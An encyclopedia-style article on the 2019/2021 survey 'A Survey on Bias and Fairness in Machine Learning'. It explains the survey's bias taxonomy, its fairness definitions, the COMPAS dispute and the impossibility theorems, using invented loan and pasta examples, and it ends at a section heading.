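# "A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning" by Mehrabi, Morstatter, Saxena, Lerman and Galstyan

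## What the survey is and how widely it is used

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019), by Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, reviews research on computer programs that learn from data and then treat some groups of people worse than others. It covers where such bias comes from, what "fair" could mean for an algorithm, and how researchers have tried to fix unfair ones. It became a standard reference, particularly for its lists of types of bias and formal definitions of fairness.

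Ninareh Mehrabi, Fred Morstatter, Nripsuta Saxena, Kristina Lerman and Aram Galstyan wrote the survey at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research funder of the US Department of Defense, supported the work. Mehrabi, the first author, was a doctoral candidate working with Galstyan and Morstatter at the institute and is now an applied scientist at Amazon.

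### Two texts under one title

"A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning" appeared on arXiv, a public server for research papers, in August 2019, and a revision followed on 17 September. The journal *ACM Computing Surveys* published the 35-page article online on 13 July 2021, in volume 54, issue 6. A matching version appeared on arXiv in January 2022. The 2019 text and the revised text of 2021 and 2022 differ in ways that matter to anyone who quotes the survey.

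In the 2019 text, Mehrabi and colleagues number 23 types of bias in a single ungrouped list. For the revised text, they sorted the types around a loop that runs from data to algorithm to user and back to data. They dropped three types (cause-effect, observer and funding bias) and added one from the analysis of maps. Their table of fairness definitions grew from seven rows to ten. They also changed their claim about their lead example, COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2019 they wrote that it tends to score Black offenders higher than white offenders "with the same profile". In the revised text they write instead that it more often wrongly predicts reoffending for Black offenders, a separate claim that requires its own evidence.

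Both texts have the same title and share one arXiv record, so a reader cannot tell from a citation dated 2019 which one the citing author read.

### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will default. It trains a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, on records of past loans. The bank then turns down new applicants the classifier flags as likely to default.

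Sex is a protected attribute here, meaning a trait on which the law or a fairness rule forbids discrimination. Mehrabi and colleagues reproduce a list of eleven such attributes from two US laws on housing and credit, including race, sex, age, marital status and receiving public assistance. A model can still discriminate when the protected attribute is left out of the data, because other details can stand in for it. Mehrabi and colleagues give the example of the postal code on a loan application, which can reveal race where neighborhoods are segregated.

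The numbers below are invented. They describe 400 applicants and what the bank's classifier does with them.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Would really default | 40 | 60 |
| Base rate | 20% | 30% |
| Defaulters the model flags | 30 of 40 | 45 of 60 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| Repayers the model flags | 16 of 160 | 28 of 140 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 20% |

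The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts. The true positive rate is the share of defaulters the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good payers it flags. "Positive" means that the model predicts the outcome, which here is default, so a positive result counts against the applicant. The classifier flags the same share of defaulters among men and women, but a man who would have repaid is twice as likely as a woman who would have repaid to be refused a loan. Whether that makes the model unfair depends on the definition of fairness. A real bank would struggle to fill in this table because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

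### What the paper contains

The survey opens with real cases. Besides COMPAS, it describes an advertising system that showed ads for science and engineering jobs to fewer women than men. The campaign was meant to be neutral, but young women are a sought-after audience and cost more to reach, so a system that kept costs down reached fewer of them. The survey also describes cameras that wrongly detected blinking in Asian faces, and two free toolkits for auditing a model, Aequitas and IBM's AI Fairness 360.

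After the cases, the survey covers types of bias, briefly discusses discrimination, and gives ten definitions of fairness. It then reviews attempts to fix bias field by field, with a table of sixteen areas ranging from classification and clustering to machine translation. It cites a finding that men filled 33% of the cooking roles in one set of training images, but only 16% in the predictions of a model trained on them, so the model had made the imbalance worse. Coverage of other areas is thin. The part on language models describes one study of recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind today's chatbots.

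The paper closes with open problems: combining the existing definitions of fairness into one, searching datasets for unfairness automatically, and doing more work on equity, defined as giving people the resources they need to succeed. Most existing definitions require only that everyone receive the same. A chart of past work by field and type of definition shows which combinations nobody had yet published on.

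### Three families of remedy

"A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning" sorts methods for reducing bias by when they are applied. Pre-processing changes the data before training, in-processing changes the training itself, and post-processing changes the outputs of a finished model. The choice depends largely on what the user has access to. A bank that buys its risk scores from a vendor cannot change the data or the training, so it can only use post-processing.

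Kamiran and Calders (2010) proposed a pre-processing method called preferential sampling. Applied to the bank, it would repeat some borderline past records and drop others until women and men defaulted at the same rate in the data used to train the classifier.

Whether resampling is a good idea depends on why the base rates differed. If more men defaulted because earlier loan officers gave them worse terms, resampling offsets that distortion. If the gap has some other cause that the bank may legitimately consider, the resampled data misrepresent the population, and the model's risk estimates will be off. The survey includes a related warning from Kamiran and Žliobaitė, who studied a dataset in which men earn more than women on average but also work longer hours. They argue that equalizing pay without accounting for hours would discriminate against men.

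Training normally looks for the model that best fits past cases. The in-processing method of Berk and colleagues (2017) adds a penalty for unfairness to that goal. In the simplest version, the model gives each applicant a score w·x, where x is the applicant's details and w is the weight the model puts on each detail. The method pairs every woman in the data with every man and squares the gap between their scores, (w·x − w·x′)². Pairs with similar real outcomes count for more. The penalty is the average over all pairs, and training looks for a model that keeps it low while still predicting well.

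A looser variant averages the gaps before squaring. Pairs in which the woman scores higher can then cancel pairs in which the man does, so the penalty can be zero even though the model treats many similar people differently. This variant protects only group averages, while the stricter formula protects individuals because it squares each gap before averaging. Berk and colleagues also measure how much accuracy a model loses in exchange for fairness, which they call the price of fairness.

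**Post-processing.** Hardt and colleagues (2016) leave the trained model unchanged and adjust the decisions based on its scores. For example, the bank could require a higher risk score before it rejects a man. This would lower the men's false positive rate from 20%, but the bank would also approve more men who default, so the men's true positive rate would drop below 75%. To make both rates equal for men and women, the bank might have to make its predictions about women worse, because it can't improve those about men without a better model.

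Separate cut-offs also create a legal problem, because the bank must use each applicant's sex when it makes a decision, and sex is a protected attribute under US credit law. A lender that did this openly would risk a claim of direct discrimination. Some methods that Mehrabi and colleagues describe avoid the problem by using the protected attribute only during training, not when the model makes predictions.

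A method for removing bias can also seem more effective than it is. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) found that word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, completed analogies by matching "man" with "computer programmer" and "woman" with "homemaker". They devised a way to remove the gender component from words that should be neutral. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued that such techniques mostly hide the bias. Mehrabi and colleagues report this objection without judging it, as they typically do with disputes over methods.

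### Who uses it, and for what

Thousands of works cite the survey, though the exact number depends on the index. Crossref, a registry for scholarly publications, counts only citations in reference lists that publishers deposit with it. Google Scholar's figure is higher because it searches the web and includes theses, reports and preprints that are not in Crossref. It also tends to combine citations of the arXiv version and the journal article, which Crossref counts separately.

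Citation counts like these are weak evidence of how much the survey is used. Many AI papers begin by noting that algorithms can be biased, and an author can cite this survey, or any of dozens of other papers, for that point without taking anything from it. If a paper does use the survey, its text will contain something specific to it, such as a definition or classification that would be different if the author had used another survey.

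A US government glossary appears to draw on the survey. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) is guidance written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, and was published as Special Publication 1270. Its closing glossary defines dozens of biases. It gives the same reference for "funding bias" and "representation bias", and the wording of both entries points to the survey. The entry on funding bias, which is the slanting of results to please whoever pays for a study, repeats the survey's sentence almost word for word and adds that the individual researcher can also be at fault.

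That match also points to the 2019 text, because funding bias is one of the three types that Mehrabi and colleagues later dropped. NIST published its glossary in March 2022, eight months after the revised text came out, so federal guidance seems to include a definition they had already removed.

In the other entry, Schwartz and colleagues define representation bias in a way that is very close to the survey's definition of sampling bias: subgroups are sampled unevenly, so trends found in one population fail to hold in another. The survey has a separate entry for representation bias, which covers samples that lack the diversity of the population. The survey describes the two biases as similar, so the mismatch does little harm, but anyone who uses both documents should compare the definitions and not rely on the names.

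The survey may have influenced more of the glossary than these two entries. The definitions of "linking bias" and "content production bias" also match sentences in the survey, though NIST credits them to another reference. The survey cites earlier work by Olteanu and colleagues for both ideas, so NIST's wording may have come from that work.

The survey also appears in teaching. Purdue University's *CS 59200EAI*, a seminar on applied machine learning and explainable AI under Bharat Bhargava, was offered in spring 2026 and again in the fall. It covers what fairness means and what makes a model unfair. The university's computer science site has a copy of the survey dated 17 September 2019. This is weaker evidence of use than a borrowed definition, since a teacher may offer the copy only as background. A student who quotes Mehrabi and colleagues on COMPAS from that copy will repeat the claim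 about offenders "with the same profile", which they had replaced by the time the journal version appeared.

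## The survey's account of where bias comes from, and objections to it

Mehrabi and colleagues wanted readers to consider the types of bias together, although NIST borrowed single definitions from the survey. Earlier researchers had sorted biases into separate groups, such as biases in the data and biases in users' behavior. Mehrabi and colleagues argue that separate groups are a poor fit because each source of bias feeds the next. Biased data can produce a biased algorithm, the algorithm's output changes what people do, and their actions become data for the next algorithm. They therefore place the types on a feedback loop that runs from data to algorithm to user and back to data.

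### The search-engine example

Search engine users click mostly on the results at the top of the list and pay little attention to the rest. The engine treats those clicks as a sign of what users want and ranks the same results high the next time, so a result can stay at the top largely because it started there.

The example is based on earlier work by Lerman, one of the survey's authors. For *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation* (2014), Lerman and Hogg paid people online to look through a list of science stories and vote for the interesting ones. Some participants saw the stories in random order, so each story's appeal could be measured separately from its position. Appeal varied by a factor of about four, and a story at the top of the list got about five times as much attention as one lower down, so position mattered roughly as much as content.

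Other participants saw the stories ranked by votes so far. After about 50 people had voted, the order almost stopped changing. Lerman and Hogg ran this version twice with separate groups. Among the most appealing quarter of the stories, they found no significant correlation between votes in the two runs. When they put the most recently recommended story first, votes matched appeal more closely.

Mehrabi and colleagues go a little further than this evidence when they write that top results gain popularity "not because of the nature of the result" but because of placement. In the experiment, more appealing stories still received more votes under the popularity ranking. That ranking also put more of the appealing stories near the top than random or most-recent-first ordering did. Clicks and votes therefore reflect both quality and position.

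The user in the loop can now be an AI model. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) tested how language models choose from a list of hotels. On average, the models recommended a hotel in first place only 3.7 percentage points more often than one in fifth place, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, the advantage of first place was about 26 points. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports weaker position bias in AI agents than in humans. But groups of agents are sensitive to early recommendations, so even a small bias could lead a whole group to settle on whatever was at the top early on.

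### The 19 types

**Data to algorithm.** The survey lists seven types of bias that algorithms can pick up from data. One is measurement bias, which comes from the choice of what to record. COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, used a defendant's earlier arrests and the arrests of friends and family as signs of risk. Police patrol minority neighborhoods more heavily, so arrests exaggerate the difference in crime between those neighborhoods and others.

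The survey illustrates representation bias, a lack of diversity in the sample, with ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to train image classifiers. Suresh and Guttag (2019) report in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that about 45% of the images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did worse at recognizing a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India.

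Aggregation bias arises when someone draws conclusions about individuals from the whole population. For example, levels of HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose diabetes, differ across ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single model may not suit any group well, even if the data represent every group equally.

The other four types on this arrow are:

- **Sampling bias:** uneven sampling of subgroups.
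- **Omitted variable bias:** leaving an important variable out of the model.
- **Longitudinal data fallacy:** treating a snapshot of different people as if it followed the same people over time.
- **Linking bias:** relying on connections between users that misrepresent how the users behave.

The survey lists five biases under "algorithm to user". Algorithmic bias is added by the algorithm and is not present in the data. It can come, for instance, from the goal its designers told it to optimize. User interaction bias comes from the interface and from users' habits. Its two subtypes are presentation bias, which arises because people can click only on what they see, and ranking bias, which arises because they favor the top of a list. Popularity bias gives popular items more exposure, even though fake reviews and bots can make an item seem popular. Emergent bias appears after release, when the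 users or their values change. Evaluation bias comes from testing a model on an unsuitable benchmark (a standard dataset for comparing models).

The survey classes historical bias as a user-to-data bias. Historical bias already exists in the world, so even perfect sampling would not remove it. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and an image search for chief executives showed mostly men. Mehrabi and colleagues leave open whether a search engine should reflect that reality.

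Population bias arises when a platform's users differ from the people a researcher wants to study. For example, women are more likely to use Pinterest, and men are more active on Reddit. Self-selection bias affects a poll when a candidate's most enthusiastic supporters are the most likely to answer. Social bias occurs when someone who meant to give a low rating raises it after seeing other people's high ratings.

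The remaining three are behavioral bias (people act differently on different platforms), temporal bias (populations and behavior change over time) and content production bias (groups differ in how they write).

### What changed between the two versions

The 2019 text already included the loop, as a figure after the list. The revised text omits three types of bias: cause-effect bias (mistaking correlation for causation), observer bias (researchers' expectations influencing a study) and funding bias. Mehrabi and colleagues had credited all three to one web page about statistical bias. These types have no obvious place on the loop because they concern how researchers run, interpret and report studies.

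Simpson's paradox is also no longer numbered separately but listed as a subtype of aggregation bias, which brought the count from 23 to 19. The other subtype, the modifiable areal unit problem, is new. It occurs when a trend on a map changes with the size of the areas used to group the data.

### Simpson's paradox, with numbers

Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. In the 2019 text, Mehrabi and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary study of pasta and body mass index. The revised text keeps the graph but drops the story. The numbers below are invented to show how the reversal works.

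| Group | Pasta per day (kcal) | BMI |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 100 | 21 |
| Athletes | 200 | 20 |
| Normally active | 300 | 25 |
| Normally active | 400 | 24 |
| Non-exercisers | 500 | 29 |
| Non-exercisers | 600 | 28 |

Within each group, BMI falls by 1 for every extra 100 kcal of pasta, but the best straight line through all six people rises by about 1.7 per 100 kcal.

The reversal happens because people who exercise less also eat more pasta in this data. At the same pasta intake, each step down in exercise, from athlete to normally active or from normally active to non-exerciser, adds 6 points of BMI. Each extra 100 kcal of pasta goes with 0.457 of a step down, on average. The overall trend is the trend within groups plus the product of these two numbers:

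−1 + (6 × 0.457) ≈ 1.74

Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend*, prove that such a reversal can occur only if the grouping variable is correlated with the supposed cause and the outcome differs between groups at the same level of that cause. In the pasta data, these conditions correspond to the 0.457 and the 6. If either were zero, the overall trend would be −1, the same as within each group. Alipourfard and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for the paradox by fitting one trend to all the data and one to each subgroup, then comparing the signs. They used it on answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and found several new cases.

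The survey's real-world example is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but within departments women did as well as men, and sometimes slightly better. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes.

Alipourfard and colleagues describe another case relevant to programs like COMPAS. The rate at which released prisoners return to prison falls over time. It may fall because people become less criminal as they age, but it would also fall if some people always reoffended and others never did. The reoffenders would go back to prison, leaving mostly the others to be counted.

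Alipourfard and colleagues argue that trends within subgroups are more likely to describe and predict what individuals do. This is often true, but it depends on what causes what. If eating pasta made people exercise less, comparing only people with the same exercise habits would hide part of the harm. Similarly, the Berkeley figures are evidence against the idea that departments generally favored men, but they don't show why women applied to the more selective departments.

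### Where the list came from

Mehrabi and colleagues say they took most of the types of bias from earlier work. Their main sources, besides Suresh and Guttag, are Olteanu and colleagues on social data, Baeza-Yates on bias on the web, and a 1996 paper by Friedman and Nissenbaum on bias in computer systems.

| Main source credited | Data to algorithm | Algorithm to user | User to data |
|---|---|---|---|
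| Suresh and Guttag | Measurement, representation, aggregation | Evaluation | Historical |
| Olteanu and colleagues | Linking | | Population, behavioral, temporal, content production |
| Baeza-Yates | | Algorithmic, user interaction | Social |
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | | Emergent | |
| Other or none | Omitted variable, sampling, longitudinal data fallacy | Popularity | Self-selection |

The survey includes five of the six sources of harm that Suresh and Guttag list. It omits deployment bias, which arises when people use a model for something other than its intended purpose. Suresh and Guttag's example is a score designed to predict reoffending that courts also use to help decide the length of a sentence. Deployment bias would have fitted well on the survey's arrow from algorithm to user.

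The authors' own research also shaped the list. Besides her work on ranking, Lerman wrote about Simpson's paradox in *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017), and her co-author Alipourfard drew the survey's graph of it. The example of linking bias comes from *Debiasing Community Detection* (2019), which Mehrabi wrote with Peng, Morstatter and Galstyan. They studied programs that sort social media users into communities. These programs often leave people with few connections in tiny groups, which analysts then ignore. In data on 10,074 Twitter users who discussed the 2016 US election, one program lost 67% of the distinct hashtags this way and another lost 13%.

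Ignoring users loses information, but Mehrabi and Peng did not test whether the ignored users belonged disproportionately to any protected group. The survey also lists linking bias among the biases in data, although the problem seems to come at least partly from the sorting programs.

### Problems with individual types

Sampling bias and representation bias are hard to tell apart, and the revision made this worse. In the 2019 text, representation bias comes from how researchers "define and sample from a population", which is close to Suresh and Guttag's wording. The revised text mentions only sampling. Suresh and Guttag were describing a distinct problem, which can occur even when the sampling is perfect. If a group makes up 5% of the population, an accurate sample of 1,000 people includes only 50 of them, and a model may learn too little about the group. A proportional sample fixes sampling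 bias, but fixing this problem requires collecting more than the group's proportional share.

**Evaluation bias** seems misplaced on the arrow from algorithm to user, because it comes from the data developers use to judge the algorithm and can arise before a product has any users. In IJB-A, a benchmark for face recognition, only 4.4% of the images show darker-skinned women, so a program that failed on all of them and got everything else right would score 95.6%.

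Mehrabi and colleagues illustrate **omitted variable bias** with a misleading example. A company predicts which customers will cancel, and then a new competitor offers the same service at half the price. The model fails because the market has changed, which is closer to emergent bias. In econometrics, omitted variable bias means that leaving out one cause distorts the estimated effect of another. The pasta study is an example of this, because leaving out exercise changes the slope from −1 to 1.74. The survey later uses the term in this standard sense.

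The longitudinal data fallacy overlaps with Simpson's paradox. In the survey's example, the average Reddit comment got shorter over time, although users who joined in the same year wrote longer comments as time passed. Alipourfard and colleagues present the same finding as a case of Simpson's paradox.

### Is there only one loop?

The survey's loop suits websites better than banks or courts. A search engine's data come from users' clicks. In the loan example, the bank's own decisions determine which data will exist. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, divide "the feedback loop" into five kinds, according to what the decision changes:

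- **Sampling loop:** who takes part. Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so its maker collects even less of their speech.
- **Individual loop:** the people themselves. Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinions.
- **Feature loop:** what the records show about a person. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score.
- **Model loop:** which cases enter the training data. A lender sees repayment only from the people it approved.
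- **Outcome loop:** the result that the model was trying to predict. A bank charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

These loops need different remedies. A bank could weaken the model loop by approving a few applicants it would normally reject and seeing whether they repay. That would not help with the outcome loop, because the extra defaults there are real and the bank's interest rate helped cause them. Pagan and colleagues find that feedback can reduce a bias as well as reinforce it, so finding a loop does not show that the bias will grow.

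### Other ways to define bias

In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) group sources of bias by following the order in which developers build a model. Their categories are a biased world, data generation, and learning. They treat "sampling bias", "selection bias" and "population bias" as names for the same thing. They also separate these sources from model bias, meaning bias in the finished model, because bias at an earlier stage may not affect the result.

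One objection is that some bias is necessary. Infinitely many rules fit any set of past cases, and most of them predict new cases badly. A learning program therefore needs a built-in preference for some rules over others, known as inductive bias, such as the assumption that a relationship is a straight line. Developers can use inductive bias to make a model fairer by allowing only rules with equal error rates across groups. The survey lists training under such constraints among its remedies, but its entry on algorithmic bias mentions design choices only as a possible cause of biased decisions.

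Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, define bias as the violation of a symmetry standard relevant to the context, an idea they take from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. Many such biases are harmless. For example, hospital records that show more prostate cancer among men than women are asymmetrical but don't need correcting. They consider a bias unacceptable only if it misrepresents something, distributes resources unfairly, or violates a valid standard of reasoning.

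This helps with the image search for chief executives. The results matched the facts of 2018, so an objection to them has to be about fairness, not accuracy. The survey's own account is less clear, because it describes bias as a source of unfairness that comes from collecting, sampling and measuring data, but historical bias would remain even if all of that were done perfectly.

The symmetry definition covers so many differences, though, that calling a system "biased" no longer implies that anything is wrong with it. The definition includes no test for which differences are unfair, so people still have to decide that themselves.

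### What a list of overlapping types can diagnose

Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge the overlap that critics complain about. They call the types of bias "intertwined" and say they put each one on the arrow "where we thought they were most effective", without claiming that it belongs only there. Predictive policing, in which a program uses arrest records to decide where to send patrols, shows why that is reasonable. The records reflect where police have already been, which is measurement bias. They may also reflect a history that led to more crime in poor neighborhoods, which is historical bias. New patrols then produce more arrests in the same places.

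Waters and Honenberger defend overlapping categories in their own scheme by comparing them to law, where it is useful to define both larceny and extortion even though someone can commit both in taking the same property. The defense works best when different labels lead to different actions. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. The detector had too few examples of women, which is representation bias, so it improves when she adds pictures of women. A colleague tries adding more records of women to a program that rates female job candidates too low, but nothing changes. The program had learned from human ratings that were unfair to women, which is measurement bias, and the added records contain the same kind of ratings.

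A list like the survey's can suggest causes to check, but it does not show which ones produced a particular bias or how much each contributed. In the loan example, the bank wrongly flagged 20% of the men who would have repaid, compared with 10% of such women. The gap could come from too few records of men or from unfair terms that earlier loan officers gave men. The bank would have to test each explanation, for instance by retraining the model with more records of men and checking whether the gap shrinks.

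## The survey's ten definitions of fairness, and why they conflict

A bank that retrains its model to close one gap between men and women may widen another, so it first has to decide what "fair" means. Mehrabi and colleagues broadly define fairness as the absence of prejudice or favoritism toward a person or group because of inherent or acquired characteristics, but the bank can't calculate anything from that definition. They add that no universal definition exists, partly because cultures differ in what they consider fair. Even computer scientists, who mostly work in the West and reuse the same datasets, have not agreed on one. The survey therefore gives ten narrower definitions.

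### The ten definitions

In the formulas below, Ŷ is the model's prediction, Y is the real outcome, and A is the protected attribute, which is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The vertical bar (|) means "among people for whom".

- **Demographic parity:** P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1). The model flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal opportunity:** P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=1). The groups have the same true positive rate.
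- **Equalized odds:** P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=y) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=y), for y=0 and y=1. The groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.
- **Test fairness:** P(Y=1 | S=s, A=0) = P(Y=1 | S=s, A=1), for every risk score s. A given score means the same chance of the outcome in both groups. Most researchers call this calibration.
- **Counterfactual fairness:** P(Ŷ[A←a]=y | X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′]=y | X=x, A=a). Here X is what the model knows about a person, and Ŷ[A←a′] is the prediction the same person would have received as a member of group a′, including any effects of membership on their other details.

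The survey's other five definitions are:

- **Conditional statistical parity:** demographic parity among people who share some legitimate factor. Berkeley's admissions came close to this within departments, though not overall.
- **Treatment equality:** the same ratio of false negatives to false positives in each group.
- **Fairness through awareness:** similar predictions for similar people, using a measure of similarity suited to the task.
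- **Fairness through unawareness:** no explicit use of the protected attribute, although a postal code may still reveal it.
- **Fairness in relational domains:** attention to people's social and organizational ties as well as their own attributes.

Whether a classifier satisfies equal opportunity can depend on which outcome counts as positive. In the earlier loan example, the bank flagged 75% of defaulters among both women and men, so it satisfied equal opportunity with default as the positive outcome. It failed with repayment as the positive outcome, because it approved 90% of the women who would have repaid and only 80% of the men.

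### How the survey sorts them

| Type | Definitions in the revised table |
|---|---|
| Group | Demographic parity, conditional statistical parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity, treatment equality, test fairness |
| Subgroup | Subgroup fairness |
| Individual | Fairness through unawareness, fairness through awareness, counterfactual fairness |

Group definitions compare a statistic across groups, while individual definitions compare predictions for similar people. Subgroup fairness applies a group rule to a large collection of overlapping subgroups. It can show that a model with equal error rates for women and men, and for Black and white people, does worse on Black women.

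The table's ten rows don't match the ten numbered definitions. The table includes subgroup fairness, which has no number, and omits the ninth definition, fairness in relational domains, without explanation. The 2019 version also left out treatment equality and test fairness, although both were in the text.

Researchers use some of these definitions far more than others. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) examined 21 studies from 2023 and early 2024 that measured a model's fairness. Eleven used equal opportunity, ten used demographic parity, eight used equalized odds and two used calibration. None used an individual or causal measure.

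### One model, several verdicts

Suppose the bank applies a model to 100 younger and 100 older applicants. The numbers are invented.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Would really default | 50 | 20 |
| Defaulters the model flags | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Repayers the model flags | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| All applicants flagged | 50 | 32 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |
| False negatives ÷ false positives | 10 ÷ 10 = 1 | 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25 |

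Equalized odds and equal opportunity both hold. Demographic parity fails because the model flags 50 younger applicants and 32 older ones. Treatment equality fails because the ratios in the last row differ. Test fairness fails because flagged younger applicants have an 80% chance of defaulting, while flagged older applicants have a 50% chance. A loan officer who knew this would have a reason to take flags on older applicants less seriously.

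Now suppose the bank wants 80% of its flags on older applicants to be right, while still catching 16 of the 20 defaulters. It can then make only four wrong flags. There are 80 older repayers, so their false positive rate must fall from 20% to 5%, and equalized odds no longer holds. If the rate stayed at 20%, the bank would wrongly flag 16 repayers and would need 64 right flags to reach 80%, but only 20 older applicants would default.

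Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule. Let p be a group's base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flags that are right:

false positive rate = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

For the older applicants, this is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If two groups have the same PPV and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

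Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They require a strict form of calibration, in which 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. They also require both groups to have the same average score among people who have the outcome, and the same average score among people who don't.

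One equation shows why these requirements conflict. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the outcome. If defaulters have an average score of m and repayers an average of n, then

p·m + (1−p)·n = p, which gives n/(1−m) = p/(1−p)

If m and n are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (m is 1 and n is 0). In the bank's case, if defaulters average 0.8 in both groups, younger repayers must average 0.2 and older ones 0.05.

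Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to meeting all the requirements only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem covers scores that people assign too, so replacing the model with a loan officer would not avoid the conflict.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants had a new arrest within two years. The scores run from 1 to 10, and it counted anything above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* contains these results:

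| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders not flagged | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the unequal errors that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a flag was about equally likely to be right for either group. Other researchers showed that the scores were calibrated. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was describing how well the product served its customers, mainly judges, and that defendants COMPAS had wrongly labeled saw it differently.

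Both sides' numbers were correct, and Chouldechova's equation shows how that is possible. Suppose COMPAS had flagged 72% of the white defendants who reoffended, and 63% of the white defendants it flagged had reoffended, the same rates as for Black defendants. The false positive rate for white defendants would still have been about 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants.

A gap in error rates can do harm even when it is unavoidable. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged defendants longer sentences. If a flag added 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend. Barr and colleagues write that equalized odds is now widely accepted to be the wrong test for COMPAS. That seems too strong, since sentences under such a policy depend directly on the error rates. Kleinberg and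 colleagues consider calibration crucial, but say it may still be important to know about the unequal errors.

ProPublica's data also contained an error that raised the share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The error inflates the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffended. It hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only from non-reoffenders and the second only from reoffenders.

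The survey claimed in 2019 that Black offenders score higher on COMPAS than white offenders "with the same profile". The closest support for this is a ProPublica regression that adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses, the seriousness of the charge and later arrests. It found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. For a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offenses and no later arrest, the coefficients imply that the chance of such a score is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. But COMPAS uses 137 features, so two people who match on these few may still have different profiles.

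The revised text refers instead to false positive rates, which ProPublica's counts support directly. This changes the claim from something like a failure of conditional statistical parity to a failure of equalized odds. The revised text also calls COMPAS "an exemplar of a discriminatory system", even though COMPAS roughly satisfies test fairness, the survey's seventh definition.

### Could one definition replace the ten?

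Mehrabi and colleagues hope that combining the definitions into one would help with their incompatibility. A shared definition would make studies easier to compare, but it could not remove a mathematical conflict. Whoever wrote it would have to decide how much calibration to give up for more equal error rates, and people affected by different errors will disagree about that. Elsewhere in the survey, Mehrabi and colleagues advise choosing a definition to suit the context, which fits the impossibility results better.

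Barr and colleagues turn that advice into a flowchart based on twelve criteria. They recommend demographic parity where rules require similar acceptance rates, and measures that focus on missed cases when testing for a deadly disease. Where base rates differ, they recommend measures based on scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. These measures still conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues proved their theorem for scores.

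Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, think researchers have not started with the basic question of what fairness is. Following Aristotle, they define it as treating equals equally and unequals unequally. Applying this definition requires three value judgments: what makes people equal for the task, which attributes to protect, and how treatment should depend on the relevant differences. On this view, only the treatment of people can be unfair, so a model cannot be unfair by itself. Inaccurate predictions can still lead to unfair treatment, even when no protected attribute is involved.

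Bothmann and colleagues imagine a world in which protected attributes have no effect on the outcome, directly or indirectly. They approximate this world by adjusting the data. For example, a non-white defendant whose number of prior offenses is at the 5th percentile for non-white people of the same age gets the number at the 5th percentile for white people of that age. Counterfactual fairness instead involves imagining the person in another group, with the effects of group membership left in place.

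Removing those effects would also remove the base-rate differences they cause, and therefore much of the conflict between definitions. But nobody can observe the imagined world, and reconstructing it requires assumptions about what causes what. Its probabilities will also differ from real ones, so a court that used them would knowingly set aside some of its information about who is likely to be arrested again. Whether it should do so depends on a judgment about responsibility that can't be made from the data.

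### Fairness to groups and to individuals

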